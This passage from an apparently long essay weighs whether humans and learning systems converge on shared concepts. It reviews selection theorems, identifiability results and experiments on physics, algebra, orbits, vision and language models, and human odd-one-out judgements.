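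Marti and colleagues then grouped people whose answers followed similar patterns, allowing for the inconsistency. They found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician, and estimated that the wider population has at least ten to thirty versions of even a common noun. The chance that two random people shared a version ranged from 14% to 70% across animals and from 13% to 33% across politicians. Yet people typically expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, even when hardly anyone did.

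The paper also reports that agreement between people averaged 50%, with a range of 33% to 62%. These figures can't be simple rates of agreement between pairs of people. If a proportion p of people choose one of two answers, two people picked at random will agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50%. The groupings are more informative than this average.

In a second experiment, most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Two people can disagree about whether seals are graceful and still point to the same animals. *Avoiding Conflict* argues more generally that speakers can coordinate without agreeing on a concept. Marti's results are therefore a serious problem for the claim that people have identical concepts, but a smaller one for the claim that they pick out the same things.

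### Two ways to cross an ocean

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Edwin Hutchins describes how Western navigators and traditional Micronesian navigators, both experts, failed to understand each other's accounts of the same physical world. A Western navigator marks a ship's position on a map as if looking down from above. A Micronesian navigator thinks of the canoe as staying still while the islands move past it. To judge progress, he pictures a third island, off to one side and out of sight, and tracks its changing direction against the points where particular stars rise and set.

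Navigators sometimes used a third island that didn't exist, so it could not have been a refuge in case of trouble, which is what some anthropologists thought it was. The navigators had great difficulty understanding what a bird's-eye map represented.

Simple geometry connects the two systems. Suppose a canoe sails 100 miles north, and the third island is 50 miles east of the halfway point. The island is to the northeast at the start, due east halfway and to the southeast at the end. When the island is midway between northeast and east, the canoe has gone about 29 miles. Each direction corresponds to exactly one distance sailed, so either navigator's concept of progress is a function of the other's. The navigators had the same sea, the same kind of eyes and the same need to reach land, but they had learned from different traditions, and neither could easily find the function.

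## Whether learning systems arrive at the summaries

The Western and Micronesian navigators both reach the island, so two good predictors don't have to use the same summary. The third premise, convergence, is about what learners end up with, and it doesn't follow from the existence of a good summary. A gear's speed may be the best small summary for predicting how a distant shaft moves. But a neural network trained on recordings of the gearbox could memorise them, or track the motor's hum if the hum always rises with the gear's speed. Either way, it would predict well until somebody replaced the motor.

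Simulated physics and pure mathematics are good places to study this gap because experimenters know the right summary in advance, and the training data contain no human language from which a network could learn it.

### What a theorem would have to prove

Wentworth uses the name "selection theorems" for results about the kinds of mind that training or evolution will produce. A theorem that closed the gap would show, roughly, that in environments of a certain kind, any learner that does well enough on a certain range of tasks contains the summary in a usable form and little else. The "little else" condition matters because a hard drive full of raw readings also determines the summary.

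Researchers also haven't settled which learners the theorem should cover. According to *Natural Abstractions*, Wentworth's working hypothesis in 2023 was that it should cover "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which would presumably include brains and neural networks.

A 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby is usually stated as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem proves only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its system as predictable as possible always responds to a given state in the same way. A regulator that did the same thing in every state could meet that condition without any information about the system.

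### Agents that must know how their world works

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes well with enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it.

A bet on whether a machine's belt is broken illustrates the proof. Suppose the belt is normally broken with probability p, and the agent has had a chance to learn this. An experimenter announces that she will cut the belt with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The chance of a broken belt is now q + (1 − q)p, and a good agent should switch its bet from "intact" to "broken" when this passes one half. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, p must be 0.2. The behaviour of an agent that bets correctly for every q therefore encodes the value of p.

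Richens and Everitt extend this to whole networks of causes. For almost all tasks of the kind they study, the agent's best choices under every such intervention reveal the causal links, and their probabilities, among all the variables that affect its payoff. The rare exceptions include tasks where a cause changes the spread of the payoff but not its average. If the agent falls slightly short of the best choices, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, so it does not apply to most of what a robot does.

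The 2025 theorem covers agents that do affect their environment, and what varies is their goals instead of their surroundings. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, the rules never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent pursues goals made of up to n successive sub-goals. For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable.

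To find out how often an action leads to a particular result, an experimenter can offer the agent a choice between two buttons. One wins if at most k of the next 100 attempts give that result, and the other wins if more than k do. If the true probability is 0.2, a competent agent will switch buttons when k is near 20. In general, the estimate of a probability P obtained in this way has an error of at most

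√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 if the agent can handle goals with 101 sub-goals, and at most 0.006 if it can handle 10,001.

Long-term goals are essential. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from the behaviour of an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, even if it chooses perfectly. But the competence condition may be stricter than necessary. When they trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly as 1/√n, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

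*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the assumptions. The result now covers agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and agents that cannot see the whole state. It also needs a narrower range of goals.

These are selection theorems, but they guarantee the wrong kind of model for Wentworth's purposes. The model is a table with an entry for every state, action and next state, or 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 entries in the experiment. If the states were arrangements of atoms, the agent would have to know what each arrangement leads to, which is the opposite of a small summary. No real agent could pursue every goal at that level of detail, so the theorem would not apply to it. The claim that the agent "contains" the model is also weak, because it means only that an observer could reconstruct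 the table from enough of the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues state clearly that this does not show how, or whether, the agent uses such a table.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, come closer to a theorem about summaries. Their agent does not know which of several environments it is in and has to remember clues. Suppose two factories look identical at a certain junction, but the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other, and a wrong turn loses 10 points. Suppose also that the agent always reaches the junction, that later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and that the agent's average score in each factory is within half a point of the best possible. Then the distributions of its memories at the junction in the two factories must differ by at least 0.9, on a scale where 0 means they are identical and 1 means they do not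 overlap.

The theorem does not require the agent to remember which factory it is in if the factories differ only in ways that never change the best action, such as the colour of a distant wall. Another theorem covers memories good enough to predict how well the agent would do at a range of simple test goals. An observer can decode the local rules of the environment from such a memory, but only their coarse features if the range of goals is narrow.

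So what an agent must remember depends on what it has to do. Two agents with the same broad goals have to make the same distinctions, but a carpenter and a truffle farmer, whose goals differ, do not. The theorem also sets only a minimum on what an agent remembers, so an agent that remembers everything would satisfy it. To show that agents form small summaries, a theorem would also have to set a maximum.

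### When matching predictions mean matching representations

Identifiability theorems give conditions under which a model's predictions determine its internal representation, apart from harmless differences such as units. The theorems assume that the models have a particular form, because predictions alone don't determine the representation, as the example of the gear and its two dials showed.

Many networks represent an input x by a list of numbers f(x) and each possible answer y by a list g(y). They give y a probability proportional to e^(f(x)·g(y)), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose two such networks, with lists of the same length, always give exactly the same probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, y and z, is f(x)·(g(y) − g(z)), so this value is the same in both networks. If the answers are varied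 enough, these equations determine f(x) completely, and multiplying either network's f(x) by a fixed matrix gives the other's for every input x.

However, trained networks never match exactly, and the guarantee no longer holds when they differ even slightly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can make nearly identical predictions and still have very different representations. The proof multiplies the lists by a larger and larger factor, which makes both models almost certain of every answer.

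For example, suppose two networks sort pictures into oaks, pines, gears and magnets, and each places the four kinds a quarter-turn apart on a circle. Oaks are opposite gears in one network and opposite pines in the other. With a scale factor of 20, each network gives the wrong answers a total probability of about four in a billion, so the two hardly ever disagree. But no matrix can turn one arrangement into the other, because multiplying by a matrix keeps opposite points opposite. The networks' outputs differ only in which wrong answers get the tiniest probabilities, and training on a realistic amount of data barely constrains those.

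### How training can favour one solution

Even if many representations predict equally well, training might favour one of them. Ziyin and Chuang (2025) proved in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* that it does in deep linear networks. These networks multiply their input by a series of matrices, so they can only calculate what a single matrix could, but researchers study them because they learn in some of the same ways as more complicated networks.

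If a network has two layers of one weight each, w₁ and w₂, and the data require w₁ × w₂ = 4, then the pairs 1 × 4, 2 × 2 and 8 × 0.5 fit equally well. But stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights using a small random sample of the data at each step, and noise in the data keeps moving them. The average squared size of these movements is proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 17 for the first pair, 8 for the second and about 64 for the third, so training drifts towards 2 × 2.

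In larger networks, the same drift determines how strongly each layer represents one feature compared with another. Ziyin and Chuang consider two networks that may differ in depth, width and the fixed layers around them. Their inputs may also differ in form, as long as an invertible matrix converts one form into the other. If each network reaches the best solution that this drift allows, every layer of one matches every layer of the other, apart from a rotation and an overall scale. Almost none of the solutions that merely fit the data match in this way.

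They list six things that break the match:

- Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours a different solution.
- Training in infinitely small steps removes the drift, so the result depends on the starting weights.
- Transforming the labels that the networks have to predict, rather than their inputs, changes the representation.
- A network may get stuck before it reaches the best solution.
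- Each network's data may contain features that the other's lack.
- The matching solution may be so sensitive to small changes in the weights that steps of a normal size cannot settle there.

Under the theorem, two networks with different inputs, or senses, can still end up with the same representation, provided that neither input loses information. They may not if their labels differ, so that they have to predict different things, or even the same things in different proportions. An explanation of shared concepts therefore has to rely on shared needs, as it does under the theorem about memory.

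The match also holds only up to a rotation, which can turn speed and temperature into their sum and difference, so the theorem doesn't imply that a network will have a separate concept of speed. The drift comes from the training method, not from distance, noise in the world or small summaries, so a learner trained differently might not share it.

### Counting the variables of a pendulum

A colour video frame of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, but two are enough to describe the state of a swinging pendulum, such as its angle and how fast it is changing. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a network could discover such a compact description from video alone. The researchers filmed or simulated nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and flames, and trained a network to predict each pair of frames from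 the pair before.

They then estimated how many independent quantities the network's internal activity contained. The method counts the data points within some distance of a given point. Doubling that distance doubles the count for points along a line and quadruples it for points on a surface. They rounded each estimate to the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs, and got the correct 2 for a single pendulum, 4 for a double pendulum and 6 for a double pendulum with an elastic arm. A further network compressed the activity into that many variables.

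These variables contained much of the information about angle and velocity, but not in a form that a physicist would recognise. To recover the angle and velocity, Chen and colleagues had to train another network on examples labelled with the right answers. For the single pendulum, the network was wrong by about 6 degrees for the angle and 43 degrees per second for the velocity, and for the double pendulum, it was wrong by about 10 degrees for each angle.

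Later work has weakened the result about the number of variables and helped explain the one about their form. When *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) reapplied the older method, it estimated 2.15, 3.52 and 4.46 variables for the three pendulums. The last would round to 4 instead of 6. A newer method gave 2.17, 4.02 and 6.00. The older method's variables also jumped suddenly within a single video, and *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes the space they form as highly disorganised. Both papers replaced these variables with ones that change smoothly, and in the first paper one of the smooth variables closely followed the pendulum's angle.

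This makes sense, because training only for prediction doesn't penalise a scrambled form that the network can easily unscramble. Smoothness is plausibly what favours a more convenient form, since real objects move continuously and any mind could use that.

More recent networks can learn useful summaries from video without so much help. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a model that predicts its own internal summary of the next frame instead of the pixels. In a block-pushing task, small networks trained on the model's internal activity could recover physical quantities. The model's prediction error jumped when an object teleported but did not rise significantly when something changed colour, as you would expect if training favours whatever helps to predict motion.

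### Whether fifty networks find the same theory

Physicists can derive a pendulum's motion from its total energy, kinetic plus potential, using William Hamilton's method, or from its kinetic minus potential energy, using Joseph-Louis Lagrange's. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, built a network that could learn either quantity. For each physical system, the network learns one function of position and velocity. A final layer, shared by all the systems, predicts acceleration by combining 172 terms calculated from that function.

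Fu and colleagues trained 50 copies of the network with different random starting weights. The individual weights varied widely, but the main pattern of activity in the final layer was strongly correlated across nearly all the copies. From this, they conclude that the networks agree. However, much of this agreement follows from the design. The 172 terms have to add up to the acceleration, so networks that predict the same acceleration will tend to have correlated terms.

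On a simple spring or pendulum, more than 90% of Fu and colleagues' networks learned a function that resembled the total energy, which is the quantity Hamilton's method uses. As the researchers added harder systems, most networks switched to the difference between kinetic and potential energy, which Lagrange's method uses. This was partly because the data came as positions and velocities, which Lagrange's method uses directly, while Hamilton's requires momentum. So the networks tended towards one theory, but that theory suited the variables the experimenters had chosen.

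Training on a variety of systems also ruled out bad theories, since many theories can explain a single spring and each new system eliminates some of them. One network predicted the spring well but failed on the pendulum, and another got as far as gravity before it failed. In a network that predicted every system well, the number of terms that mattered for the spring fell from 20 to 6 as the network learned more systems.

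### One algebra problem with several solutions

A problem in pure mathematics with exactly one right answer is a cleaner test than physics. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on group composition. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined, such as the different ways to shuffle a few cards. The network receives two operations and must output the single operation that has the same effect as doing both.

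Mathematicians can represent each operation by a matrix, so that combining operations means multiplying matrices. There are usually several such representations. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their networks used this method, and that the full family of available representations could be listed. But which representations a given network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) questioned the method. It used the same experimental setup and found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices. Instead, they seemed to use cosets, which are equal-sized sets of related operations. For example, three cards shuffled twice can end up in six orders. Knowing the top card leaves two possible orders, and also knowing the middle card leaves one. You can work out the top card by following it through both shuffles and ignoring the others. On this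 account, the network adds up the evidence from many such partial answers and picks the operation that fits the most of them.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) notes that the coset pattern guarantees perfect answers only under additional conditions, which the earlier work had not checked. Careful researchers studied the same sort of network and disagreed about what it was doing, which is a reason for caution about all experiments of this kind.

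Each partial question is a good small summary of a shuffle. There are more of them than a network needs, so two networks can learn different sets and both always give the right answer. This counts against the strong claim that each problem has one natural set of summaries, but not against the weaker claim that learners take their summaries from a common set. It also doesn't test Wentworth's reason for expecting agreement, which is that noise and distance remove the details, because an algebra table has neither.

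### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained these orbits by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network would also get from orbits to the force law. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. The network had 109 million adjustable weights, and it predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 means no error).

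They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and it did badly. When they searched for a formula that matched its predicted forces, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and in three of the five the force did not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true positions, velocities and masses recovered Newton's law every time.

This is a striking failure, but part of the test was harder than it looks. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a light planet follows almost the same path whatever its mass is. The paths therefore reveal very little about the planet's mass, which the comparison model was given. The simulation also left out the pull of the planets on one another, so every planet moved in a nearly perfect ellipse. Learning Newton's laws rather than Kepler's would not have helped a network fit the training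 data.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame some of the failure on how the original network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other but never did so precisely. The best straight-line estimate of a bin's position from the network's internal representation had an R² of only 0.86, and the network needed accurate positions to calculate distances.

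Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They varied how many past positions each network received, and measured how well a weighted sum of its internal activity matched either the gravitational force or the size and shape of the ellipse.

| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
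|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is all that Newton's law requires. With 100 positions, the network could fit an ellipse and extend it, which gave better predictions because fitting a long curve averages out the noise. So the same kind of network, trained on the same orbits, learned to represent different quantities depending on how many past positions it was given.

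Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, the ellipse looks more like a success, though Liu and colleagues treat it as a failure to find the deeper theory. The ellipse's size, shape and direction stay the same throughout the orbit, and you can work them out from any long enough stretch of it. They are conserved quantities, which the telephone theorem predicts will survive over long times. The force, by contrast, changes from moment to moment. The law connecting force to distance is the same in every example, so it has zero entropy, and the theory of summaries gives no reason for a learner to have a variable for it.

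The two networks also contain much the same information. With the sun's pull fixed, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the force. The networks differ in which quantities are easy to read, as the two navigators did. This would matter if a second planet came close enough to bend the orbit, because the ellipse would keep changing, but the force law would still work with one more term added.

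### When a shortcut is good enough

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict the next move, then trained them a little further to reconstruct the board. The networks often got the board wrong, but the boards they produced still allowed the same legal moves as the real ones, so the networks had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move.

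An even simpler experiment shows when "enough" is less than the full state. A walker on a line of five positions can step left, step right or stay put, but cannot walk off either end. At positions 2, 3 and 4, all three moves are legal, so a network that only has to predict which moves are legal next can treat those positions as one. When Vafa and colleagues gave the trained networks new tasks that depended on the walker's position, the networks tended to confuse positions with the same legal moves.

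Predicting further ahead removes the ambiguity. Two steps to the left are possible from position 3 but not from position 2, and two steps to the right are possible from 3 but not from 4. A network that has to predict which pairs of moves are legal must therefore distinguish all five positions. On a line of 100 positions, it would have to predict 50 moves ahead to distinguish position 50 from position 51. As in the theorem about agents that care only about the next step, a system that predicts only a few steps ahead needs a summary of only what affects those steps.

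Limited memory may also encourage good summaries. A transformer can use the walker's whole history for each prediction, so it can work out the position afresh each time. A recurrent network has to carry forward whatever it will need in a limited memory. On the line of five positions, one type of recurrent network scored 0.78 and the transformer scored 0.48, where 1 means always treating histories that end at the same position alike. These results are only a hint, because the two designs differ in other ways and the transformer scored higher in Othello.

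None of these experiments measured mediation or redundancy, the two conditions for a natural latent. A direct test, along the lines Wentworth proposed in 2021, could start with a simulated gearbox in which the gear's speed nearly satisfies both. The experimenters would train networks of many designs to predict one part of the gearbox from another, then measure how many bits of uncertainty about the speed remained given each network's internal state. They would also have to measure how much computation it took to read the speed from that state, and check whether the networks represented the speed more clearly than other quantities that were just as easy to calculate but failed the conditions.

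Until someone does this, the best guess is that a learner arrives at the summary when it has to predict far ahead, in varied conditions, with too little memory to keep the raw data. Even then, it may store the summary in an unfamiliar form unless something else, such as smoothness, favours a familiar one. If the hum of the motor rises with the gear's speed in every recording, training doesn't favour tracking the speed over the hum. Adding recordings of quiet motors and slipping belts would favour tracking the speed.

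## Whether humans and machines share concepts because of physics

Networks that learn only from simulated physics have no human language to copy, but the large models people use every day learned from enormous amounts of human text and photographs. If these models' concepts resemble ours, physics is only one possible reason. It helps to establish first how close the resemblance is.

### Comparing two networks

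Researchers compare two networks by looking at which things each one represents as similar. They can't compare the networks' internal activity number by number, because one network may describe a picture with 768 numbers and the other with 4,096, and the tenth number in one has no connection with the tenth in the other. A popular method for comparing these similarities has four steps.

1. Collect 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, each with its caption.
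2. Run the pictures through a vision network. For each picture, find the ten others with the most similar lists of numbers.
3. Run the captions through a language model and find each caption's ten nearest neighbours in the same way.
4. Count how many of the ten neighbours are the same items in both networks, divide by ten, and average over all 1,024.

If a photograph of a lighthouse and its caption share three of their ten nearest neighbours, they score 0.3. Two unrelated networks would average 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The method does not measure how a network divides information into variables, so even a perfect score would not show whether a network stores speed and temperature separately or as their sum and difference.

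Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used this method to argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they learn from. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Language models that predicted text better also matched vision networks better. The highest scores were about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, which is sixteen times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

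Huh and colleagues' claim is close to Wentworth's convergence premise, but their reasoning doesn't involve distance or small summaries. They argue that fewer representations are suitable for a network that has more tasks to do, and that a larger network is more likely to find the best one. They also expect networks to tend toward simple solutions, which narrows the range further.

They prove a version of the claim for an idealised world made of separate events, where each sensor records every event with its own unique symbol. A common kind of learner has to judge whether two records come from nearby moments. At its best, it represents events a and b with a similarity of

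log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

apart from a constant. Suppose lightning and thunder each appear in 1% of records and they appear together in 0.5% of pairs. The ratio is 0.005 / 0.0001 = 50, and its logarithm to base 2 is about 5.6. A network that learns from pictures and one that learns from words will both arrive at 5.6, because changing the symbols doesn't change how often the events go together. The proof fails if a sensor loses information, as a caption does if it describes both events as "a storm".

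### Correcting the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike just by chance. Some measures compare the overall pattern of similarities instead of each item's neighbours. With thousands of numbers per picture and only 1,024 pictures, these measures show accidental matches even between random lists of numbers. Researchers also don't know in advance which layers to compare, so they usually try every pair and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one gives 768 chances for a lucky match.

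They correct for this by repeatedly shuffling the captions, so that they no longer match the pictures, and rerunning the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers. The threshold t is the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. A real score s becomes (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if s is below t. For example, with a threshold of 0.20, a score of 0.30 becomes 0.125.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. It reduced the correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the quality of the language model from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that as networks improve, their representations become more similar in which things are near each other, but not in how far apart those things are.

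With only 1,024 pictures, though, nearest neighbours need not be very similar. If two of the pictures show cars, each may be the other's nearest neighbour in both networks because nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures, a vision network might match a car with another photographed from the same angle, while a language model matches the car's caption with a caption about the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the score for one vision network and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

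A score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million items, so there is real agreement. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, the score hardly changed with the size of the collection. They conclude that vision and language networks agree about broad categories but organise the members of each category differently. Longer captions reduced the difference, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

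One of their results fits this description poorly. They ranked pairs of photographs by similarity and compared the rankings. Across all the photographs, agreement between vision and language networks was only 51–58% of the agreement among vision networks. Within single categories, where the disagreement should be greatest, it was 77–85%.

Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models match vision networks less well than the 2024 trend predicted, at least when they measured the models' ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge. The captions may partly explain this. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues compared 21 language models with a recent vision network. The correlation between a language model's score on a test of general knowledge and its match with the vision network was 0.46 on Wikipedia's short, noisy captions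 and 0.66 on detailed descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after another model had cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length.

Their scores give a sense of scale.

| Comparison, using ten neighbours among 1,024 items | Score |
|---|---|
| Chance | about 0.01 |
| Vision and language, short noisy captions | about 0.14 |
| Vision and language, detailed captions | above 0.3 |
| Two vision networks or two language models | about 0.5 |

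With detailed captions, separately trained networks matched each other better than the two halves of CLIP did, even though CLIP was trained to connect pictures with captions. But all these scores come from small collections, so by Koepke's standard they measure coarse agreement. Herbst and colleagues also found that about 100 dimensions contained most of the agreement, while the language models use 1,536 to 5,120. This gives some support to the idea that minds share small summaries, although a sample of 1,024 pictures can't reveal very many dimensions anyway.

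Making networks larger may not remove the remaining differences. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that the mismatch between vision and language is a property of the data, so it will persist at any network size. They also found that models combining vision and language fail less often when the two match better.

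### Translating without a dictionary

The theorem about natural latents guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can find it. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, 2025) found translations between embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a single list of numbers. They did this without giving their program any pairs of lists that came from the same passage.

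The program received a million lists from each of two models, and no passage appeared in both sets. It learned to convert lists from either model into a common form and then into the other model's form. One part learned to detect converted lists, and the rest learned to produce lists that this part couldn't distinguish from genuine ones. With only this training, the program could convert the list for a passage about cats into a realistic list for a passage about taxes. Jha and colleagues therefore also required that a list converted to the other model's form and back match the original, and that lists for similar passages stay similar after conversion.

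The researchers tested each translation by finding its closest match among 8,192 genuine lists from the other model. For two models built on different underlying networks, the closest match was the right passage 99% of the time. Some other successes are less impressive, because three of the models used the same type of underlying network, and their lists matched almost perfectly without translation. On medical records, which were unlike the training text, success ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the pair of models. Translations into the form used by CLIP, a model trained partly on pictures, found the right passage at most 35% of the time and in some cases almost never.

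This method works only if the lists form an irregular shape. If passages were spread evenly around a circle, no program could work out how far to turn one circle to match the other. The text models must therefore have clumps and gaps in much the same places. For networks with similar tasks and data, this is the best evidence so far that one network's concepts can be translated into another's with a practical amount of computation. But the clumps and gaps are in English text written by people.

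### Which object is the odd one out

Researchers often infer how people represent objects by showing them three and asking which is the odd one out. A public collection contains 4.7 million such answers about 1,854 objects. That is less than half a percent of the billion or so possible trios, but it is enough to work out a short list of numbers for each object, measuring qualities such as how animal-like, round or metallic it is. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and the odd one out is the object outside the most similar pair.

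Suppose a ladybird scores 2 for "animal" and 2 for "round and red", a grasshopper scores 2 and 0, and a red button scores 0 and 2. The ladybird's similarity to each of the others is 4. Two minds with these same two dimensions can still disagree about which is the odd one out. A mind that gives slightly more weight to being an animal will pick the button, and one that gives more weight to appearance will pick the grasshopper.

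Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, simulated 20 million choices by VGG-16, an image-recognition network from 2014, and derived 70 dimensions from them, compared with 68 for people. Most of the human dimensions concerned what things are, while most of the network's concerned how things look or a mixture of the two. Four other networks also relied more on appearance than people did. The correlation between VGG-16's similarities and people's was 0.55, so each accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other.

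Even the best-matched dimensions, with correlations of up to 0.80, could be misleading. The network's counterpart of "animal" was low for some animals and high for cages and mesh, presumably because animals often appear behind them in photographs. Someone who looked only at the top-scoring pictures would have thought the network had the human concept.

Language models seem closer to people. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements from models and derived 66 dimensions that people could interpret. The dimensions grouped objects much as humans do and corresponded to patterns of activity in several brain regions, though Du and colleagues describe the models' concepts as "not identical" to human ones. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026),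 the models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. Both are far behind today's models, so the details may be out of date.

Often a network already has most of the information it needs to agree with people. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, adjusted networks' representations with a simple linear transformation, roughly like changing the weights in the ladybird example. Fitting the transformation to one set of human judgements also improved agreement with two other sets. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes a network trained to predict human choices, which it did correctly 61.7% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and people disagree so much that no model could exceed about 66.7%. Using this network to retrain a variety of others raised their agreement with people by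 between 21% and 74%. A machine that doesn't sort things our way may therefore learn to do so fairly easily.

People and language models can also form similar broad categories but differ in the detail they keep. Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) compared language models' groupings of words with categories from classic psychology experiments, such as birds and furniture. They scored each grouping by how much it compresses the words and how much the members of each group differ, which resembles the trade-off for colour words. The models' broad groups resembled people's, but the models were poor at predicting which members people find typical, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The models' groups also scored as more efficient than the human ones. Shani and colleagues take this to mean that people give up some compression to keep useful detail. But the score measured differences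 between words using the models' own numerical representations of them, which gave the models' groups an advantage.

People lack some concepts that machines have. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They searched for directions in its internal activity that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept the concepts that another network could learn from examples and that were uncommon in human games. Four grandmasters then solved chess positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar ones, and solved new positions. All four did better afterwards, though with so few players, practice may account for some of the gain. The experiment is evidence that people can learn at least part of a concept they lacked, and it counts against the claim that people and machines facing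 the same problem will already have the same concepts.

### The people in the data

Vision networks and language models could both learn to associate unicorns with rainbows and princesses, even though unicorns don't exist. They would agree because people draw and write about these things together, and the same process could explain why the models agree about horses.

A language model learns about the world from text written by people whom the world has affected. This is roughly a Markov chain, so the model can't have more information about the world than the text contains. Suppose a language model has a 99% chance of grouping oaks with pines if physics makes every good learner do so, and a 98% chance if it only copies people. Finding that it groups them together would then raise the odds of the physics explanation over the copying one by a factor of about 1.01.

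Photographs also involve human choices, since people decide what to photograph, where to stand and which pictures to publish. The similarity in Huh and colleagues' proof depends on how often events appear together in the data, so a network that learns from wedding albums will put cakes closer to white dresses than a network that learns from randomly placed cameras. Huh and colleagues also found that colours had similar arrangements in text and in photographs, and that both resembled human judgements of colour. But camera makers designed the red, green and blue sensors to suit human eyes.

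There is some direct evidence that data matter more than size. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a network's size and design had essentially no effect on how well it agreed with people, while its training data and objective mattered much more. Networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects. A crown counts as royal because of what people do with it, which is hard to see in a photograph.

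Text also omits some of what people know. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models and people on about 4,442 words. Models without sensory experience recovered the features of human concepts that don't depend on sensation or movement, but not those that do. Written descriptions of sensations, such as the smell of a rose, are apparently not enough for models to recover these features.

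Averaging over many people doesn't remove the problem. One caption of a scene may mention the dog and another the sofa, so a comparison based on a single caption is noisy. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, estimated how well networks would match if each scene had unlimited captions. A language model with 22 million adjustable weights had scored higher than models about 300 times larger, but after this correction it scored lower than one family of larger models on video clips. But if every writer mentions the dog and nobody mentions the skirting board, the average caption will do the same. Kutlu acknowledges that the corrected score measures agreement with the typical human caption, not with the scene itself.

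The choice of test objects also favours agreement. The 1,854 objects in the odd-one-out studies have common English names and are easy to photograph. A network might have hundreds of concepts that cut across these names, and a test made of human categories would be unlikely to reveal them.

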